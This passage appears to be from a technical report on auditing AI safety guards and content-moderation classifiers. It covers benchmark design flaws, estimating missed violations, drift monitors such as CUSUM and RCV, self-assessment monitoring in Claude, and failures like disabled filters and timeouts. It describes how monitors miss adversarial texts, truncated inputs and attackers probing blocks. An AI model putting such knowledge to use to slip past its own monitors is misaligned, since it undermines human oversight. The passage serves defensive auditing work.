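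*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design an auditor needs. Its guard checks records of what an AI agent did. In some of the data, a permission, threshold or exception in the policy changes while the record stays the same, and in the rest, the agent's actions change while the policy stays the same. Related versions are either all in the training set or all in the test set. On 1,000 test items, half of them violations, the 8-billion-parameter guard was right 89.5% of the time.

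The published scores combine all the items, so they don't measure how often a change of policy changed the verdict. A guard that ignores the rule would get exactly one item right in any pair with the same record but opposite labels. If a share q of the items belonged to such pairs, its accuracy could be at most 1 − q/2, so it could reach 89.5% only if q were no more than 21%. Feng and colleagues could settle the question by publishing q and the pair score, without running the guard again. OpenAI's multi-policy score for gpt-oss-safeguard also doesn't measure how often a verdict changed with the policy.

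**PolicyGuardBench.** Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, paired 733 records of an AI agent using websites with 2,195 rules to make 59,997 training and test items. Each record appears with about 82 rules on average, so the record alone should be a poor guide to the label. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard they trained on these data, was right 90.1% of the time.

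But some of the acceptable items pair a record with a randomly chosen rule from the same website. A guard may pass these just by noticing that the rule is unrelated to what the agent did, which is the kind of matching LPG was good at. The rules alone might also reveal the labels, as they do in SafePyramid, and the main comparison does not include a model that reads only the rule.

Wen and colleagues argue that their guard has not just learned quirks of the data, because accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.8% on websites left out of training. The small drop makes it unlikely that the guard memorised particular rules. But the guard could still be checking only whether the rule and the record concern the same subject, which would work on any website. A better test would pair each record with two rules about the same action, only one of which the agent broke.

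To test LPG, Li and colleagues removed the violated rules from 30% of DynaBench's violating conversations, relabelled those conversations as safe, and shuffled many of the other rule lists. LPG was right 72.2% of the time and DynaGuard-4B 59.5%. But only about a third of the conversations were still violations, so labelling every conversation safe would have scored about 66%. These scores also combine removed and shuffled rules, and the paper does not report LPG's accuracy on the removals separately.

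### When the explanation and the verdict disagree

Some policy-conditioned guards also explain their verdicts, but it is risky for an operator to take a sensible explanation as evidence that the guard applied the rule. LPG, for example, usually cited the right rule even though its verdict hardly depended on what the rule said.

A guard can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and an ordinary accuracy score still counts that verdict as correct. Feng and colleagues asked each model to list every rule that the agent broke. Their published totals imply that the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard correctly flagged 411 of 500 violations but gave the right list for only 287 of them. GPT-5.2 flagged 469 and gave the right list for 235.

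Training can teach a guard to write plausible explanations that play no part in its verdict. Li and colleagues trained LPG on reasoning that a larger model wrote after they gave it the correct verdict. AdaGuard's training rewarded correct verdicts without checking whether the explanations were true, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the explanations' quality. In its fast mode, DynaGuard writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict.

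Reasoning before the verdict does not always help either. Hoover and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-8B, a guard trained to reason about safety but not about custom rules. Reasoning raised its average F1 on six safety benchmarks from 75.1% to 81.5%, but lowered its F1 on DynaBench from 51.1% to 22.0%. The drop may have occurred because the guard reasoned about general safety and so overlooked violations of harmless-looking business rules.

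None of these studies counts how often a guard's written reasoning supports one verdict while its final label gives the other. An auditor can measure this by hiding the label and asking two people which verdict the reasoning supports. The items should be a random sample that includes correctly labelled ones, because contradictions can also occur there. The auditor should then swap the rule and repeat the exercise. If the reasoning follows the new rule but the label does not, the guard has failed the test, because the operator's software acts on the label.

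## Checking a guard in service and from outside

Once the health chatbot is live, nobody has a correct label for each new message. The operator can read the messages the guard flags and count the false positives, but nothing marks a missed violation among the messages the guard passed. An outside auditor may not be able to read any of the messages.

### Estimating how many violations the guard misses

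In the earlier example of a million messages, the guard flags 9,990 acceptable messages and 900 of the 1,000 violations. It passes the other 989,110 messages, including the 100 violations it missed. Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 passed messages should expect to find about one miss, and 36% of the time they will find none.

If the reviewers find exactly one missed violation, the best estimate is 99 misses, because each message in the sample represents about 99 passed messages, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 550. Even if they have read every flagged message and know that 900 are violations, the guard's recall could be anywhere from 62% to 99.7%. To estimate the number of misses to within about 50%, they would have to read roughly 150,000 messages.

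Reviewers can often do better by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. They divide the passed messages into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and then reweight the results:

Estimated misses = Σ N_b × (m_b / n_b)

Here N_b is the number of passed messages in band b, n_b is the number the reviewers read, and m_b is the number of misses they found. Suppose 20,000 passed messages scored close to the threshold and the other 969,110 scored lower. If the reviewers read 5,000 from each band, each miss they find in the upper band counts as 4 misses and each one in the lower band counts as about 194. The table shows the standard error of the estimate for two ways the 100 misses might be spread.

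| Misses close to the threshold | Misses with lower scores | Standard error, 10,000 messages at random | Standard error, 5,000 from each band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 99 | 64 |
| 20 | 80 | 99 | 125 |

If most misses have low scores, sampling near the threshold makes the estimate worse. About two times in three, the reviewers will find no miss in the lower band and will estimate about 20 misses in total instead of 100. There is reason to expect low-scoring misses, because Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that guards tend to give confident "safe" verdicts to the unsafe texts they miss. The score is therefore a poor guide to where the misses are. Reading only messages near the threshold is worse still, because no reweighting can account for messages that had no chance of selection.

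### Using another classifier as the reference

A second classifier can read all the traffic and point reviewers to likely misses. Anthropic has built one into Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude then assesses the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory.

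On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a model that Anthropic prompted for the task, so the 78% measures agreement with that model, and true recall could be higher or lower.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations really break the policy. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and also flags 200 acceptable ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of the stronger classifier's 1,000 flags, or 780 conversations, including 580 to 780 real violations. It may also flag none, some or all of the 200 violations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 98%. The false-positive rate has the same problem, because a real violation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive.

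The training method makes the two classifiers more likely to miss the same things. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Claude learned to write these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and inherits that model's blind spots. But when Anthropic removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data, self-assessment still caught nearly the same share of those conversations.

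Shared blind spots also undermine a common way to estimate how many violations a guard misses, which is to compare its results with a second classifier's. If the guard finds 900 real violations, the second classifier finds 850, and 765 are on both lists, the estimated total number of violations is 900 × 850 / 765, or 1,000. This assumes that the second classifier is equally likely to find a violation whether or not the guard found it. If both find the same easy cases and 840 are on both lists, the estimate falls to 911, which implies that the guard missed 11 violations instead of 100.

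Because violations are rare, most flags on individual conversations could be false alarms even at a 1% false-positive rate. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. If errors were independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations a day would, at that rate, get three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000. But errors may not be independent, because a hospital's staff could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Grouping also helps little when a health chatbot's user asks for self-harm instructions only once.

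Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. These discoveries show that the extra check is useful, but its recall cannot be calculated from them because nobody knows how many similar cases it missed.

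### Detecting a change after release

Reading thousands of messages every week takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble that don't require labels. The simplest is a change in the guard's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set of earlier ones. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of messages in each set that scored at or below it. It raises an alarm if the two shares differ by more than a limit at any score.

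Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers. Each simulation began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 texts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or long texts with a harmful passage. The monitor raised an alarm in every simulation, but in 106 of them it raised the alarm before the new texts arrived or also raised one on a comparison stream of harmless prompts. Leong counts the other 694, or 86.8%, as valid detections. With the 100-score window, these alarms came after 40 new texts on average.

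The tests show that the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the new texts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so a guard that correctly gave the harmful texts high scores would also trigger the alarm. Leong had a language model paraphrase the harmful prompts, but in a manual check about 14% to 20% of the results were refusals. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify made little difference to detection times for the two classifiers checked.

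A more serious problem was that the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the harmless opening. The alarms on those texts therefore cannot be evidence that the monitor detected the harmful passages. An operator whose software cuts off long messages could get the same misleading result in service.

Changes in harmless traffic can also trigger alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Missed attacks are more dangerous. In a small test with 22 texts written to fool that classifier, the monitor on its scores raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs. Most of those texts scored as low as harmless messages, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

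A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that persist. It keeps a running total that rises when a message looks unusual and falls slightly when one does not, but never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In Leong's simulation with artificial scores, CUSUM took about 930 messages to detect a change when new texts made up a steady 4% of messages, while the window method worked reliably only when they made up at least 20%. If requests to the health chatbot for self-harm instructions rose tenfold, from 0.04% of prompts to 0.4%, the change would still be far smaller than any that Leong tested.

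Sandoval and Topcu apply CUSUM to estimates of whether the guard's verdicts are wrong. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), adds two probes to the guard. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the operator's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The probes are separate because a wrong "safe" verdict lets a violation through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something acceptable. RCV reverses a verdict if it is more likely wrong than right.

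On one data set, RCV raised the share of Llama Guard 3's verdicts that matched the policy from 86.4% to 92.6%. It caught 70% of the unsafe texts that the guard had passed, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 4.9% to 8.0%. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the reference labels by applying a written policy. Its labels agreed well with human labels, but they still reflect one model's reading of the policy.

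If doubtful verdicts become more common than in normal traffic, RCV raises an alarm and the operator labels fresh messages. An audit uses 300 labels to update the probes and another 300 to test them. The update passes if recall and the false-positive rate are each no more than 5 points worse than before the change. If it fails, the operator can try up to three more times, each time with 300 new labels. If those attempts also fail, the operator has to retrain the guard itself.

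| Test of RCV on Llama Guard 3 | Result |
|---|---|
| New kinds of harmful text detected | 100 of 100 runs |
| Share of traffic from the new category at the first alarm, median | 11.5% |
| Alarms on unchanged traffic | 14 of 90 runs |
| Changes repaired without retraining the guard | 79 of 100 |
| Labels used per change, median | 600 |

In each detection run, the new category grew steadily from 0% to 30% of traffic over 19,000 messages. By the time it reached 11.5%, about 420 messages from that category had arrived, so the monitor was reliable but too late to prevent the first misses.

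A simpler monitor that compared only the guard's scores did about as well at detection. It also found all 100 changes, at a median of 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. RCV's advantage is that it can use the new labels to correct the verdicts. But "repaired" overstates some of the 79 successes, since only 44 of the accepted updates had higher recall on held-out texts than the old probes. With just 300 test labels, the recall estimates also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some updates may have passed the 5-point limit by chance.

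The monitor can also become less sensitive with use. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one new category followed another, and after each repair the monitor treated the latest category as normal traffic. In two of the sequences, the last new category never triggered an alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the guard was missing violations. An operator should therefore label a small random sample on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms.

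### What an outside auditor can learn from each kind of access

All these checks require something from the operator or vendor. The table shows what an auditor can do with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can measure | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Recall, false positives and flip rates on the auditor's own texts, at the current threshold | Whether the scores are calibrated, or whether another threshold would work better |
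| Scores | The same, plus AUROC, calibration and the effect of a new threshold | Which confident verdicts on unlabelled messages are wrong |
| Weights | The same, plus the guard's activations and the effect of retraining, on a copy that stays fixed | Whether the operator runs that copy with the same settings |
| Traffic logs | The share of violations, precision in service, estimated misses, and what followed each flag | Anything that the operator's software did not record |

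An auditor with a guard's weights can test it thoroughly, including on new policies that the logs don't cover. The auditor still needs the logs to count errors in service and estimate how many violations the chatbot receives. Access to the weights also helps in finding misses. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the guard's score instead of its activations, RCV caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the unsafe texts that the guards had passed.

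Outside evaluators often have neither. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which tested such detectors, acknowledges that its evaluators had no access to the monitoring systems of the leading AI companies. Sometimes even the vendor does not keep the messages. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a service for customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's cloud. An auditor would presumably need each customer's permission to check the service's flags against the conversations.

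CorrectGuard is designed to check a guard's verdicts in services whose privacy rules forbid people to read users' messages. A separate model receives the message and the guard's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. This model learns from public labelled texts and needs no access to the guard's scores or weights. Faulkner and colleagues tested the method on 13 public data sets.

With GPT-5.4 as the separate model, the best version correctly predicted whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right 84% of the time, averaged over data sets that it had not learned from. Always trusting the guard would have been right 58% of the time. The corresponding figures were 79% and 68% for Qwen3Guard, and 83% and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard. These gains may only mean that GPT-5.4 is a better moderator than the guards, because when there are two possible labels, predicting that a verdict is wrong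 amounts to choosing the other label. Having GPT-5.4 classify the messages directly would show whether seeing the guard's verdict helps, but the published comparison does not include this test.

CorrectGuard is more useful for ranking verdicts than for estimating a guard's overall accuracy. Smaller models that gave a probability for each verdict ranked doubtful verdicts sensibly, but their average calibration error was at least 20 points. An operator could take their estimate of 75% accuracy as a warning when the guard was right 95% of the time. Using the best ranking for each guard, the operator could accept 38% to 52% of the verdicts with an error rate of 15% and send the rest to a stronger model.

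Some privacy rules also forbid a model from reading the messages. Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing each message with a scrambled numerical representation of its meaning. At an error rate of 10%, the operator could then accept only 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards'. All three guards have public weights and stood in for commercial services, so the method still needs to be tested on a real one.

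**Commercial services.** An auditor can test a hosted moderation service without the vendor's help by sending it labelled texts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services this way, using about five million queries. The services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They missed hateful messages in coded language, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech. Such an audit can show that a service makes these errors, but not how often they occur in a particular customer's traffic.

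The result may also stop being true without notice, as happened when Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. A customer can watch for such changes by sending the same stored prompts every week. If an update changes 1% of verdicts on prompts of that kind, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict. Some services give varying answers to the same prompt, so the customer first has to measure how many verdicts differ between two runs on the same day. Comparing scores makes the check more sensitive, because they can change even when no verdict does.

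**Tests that the vendor chose.** Outsiders without access have to rely on the vendor's figures. Anthropic reports that a classifier detected 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons, with no false positives, in a preliminary test that used only synthetic text. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), one list of synthetic prompts was used for both training and testing. If so, the test shows little about how the classifier handles real users' wording, even if no prompt appeared in both parts.

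The published figures also imply that nuclear weapons questions made up about 73% of the test, because the classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2% and all its errors were misses. Such questions are rare in real traffic, so the false-positive rate matters far more there. If the test had 100 acceptable texts, for example, finding no false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The test is too weak to support Anthropic's conclusion that the system would not flag legitimate educational or medical discussions. Anthropic's own *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

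### What happens after a flag

A correct verdict protects people only if the product acts on it, and sometimes the guard returns no verdict, for example because it is overloaded or takes too long. The operator's software must then pass the message or block it. Suppose this happens with 0.5% of the million messages in the earlier example. If the failures are unrelated to content, passing those messages lets through about five more violations, while blocking them turns away nearly 5,000 more acceptable messages, so passing them looks like the better choice.

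But failures may be more common on violating messages. If the guard times out on 20% of them and those messages are let through, recall falls from 90% to 72%. Leong found a similar pattern in general models that reason before giving a safety score. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 output tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, and about 117 for half of the harmful prompts with added text meant to mislead a classifier. The study does not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of length.

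With a limit of 16 tokens, o3 and two other models each returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. If the operator's software reads an empty answer as a default score, the failure appears in the log as a normal verdict. An auditor should switch off the guard in a test copy of the product, or make it return an empty answer, and check what happens to harmless and violating messages.

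A guard can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from one of Anthropic's risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so sampling the guard's logs could not have revealed the problem. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the number of replies from the main model with the number of verdicts from the guard.

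A system can respond to a flagged message in ways other than refusing. In one of its systems, Anthropic screens all exchanges with a lightweight classifier and sends those it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can produce more false positives because users never see them, but the second can't recover the violations that the first misses. If the first catches 95% of violations and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. For conversations about suicide or self-harm on Claude.ai, an Anthropic classifier directs users to support, so a false positive inconveniences the user much less than a blocked answer would.

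Blocking a message immediately can also help an attacker, who learns which wording failed. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block messages immediately lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic runs it in the background instead, so users do not know that it has flagged them. However, this delays any response. A nightly review may be soon enough to stop a fraud ring, but too late to help someone who is about to hurt themselves.

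A guard can also flag more messages than human reviewers can read. In the example, the guard flags 10,890 messages, including 900 violations. If the reviewers have time for 2,000 of them and pick at random, they will see about 165 violations. The guard's recall is 90%, but only 17% of violations get a response. Sorting the flags by priority would help, provided the auditor checks how many violations are among the flags that reviewers read.

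A company may have no published rule for its most serious measures. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two users' conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. Outsiders cannot test whether a company applies its threshold consistently if they don't know what it is.

In the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%, but that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than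 100 times.

If the alleged scores are correct, a lower threshold would not have fixed the problem, because the classifier had already flagged many messages with high confidence. The health chatbot's auditor can find this kind of failure before launch by sending test conversations with repeated signs of risk through the whole product. For each conversation, the auditor records whether the guard flagged it, what the user saw, whether a person reviewed it, and how long that took.
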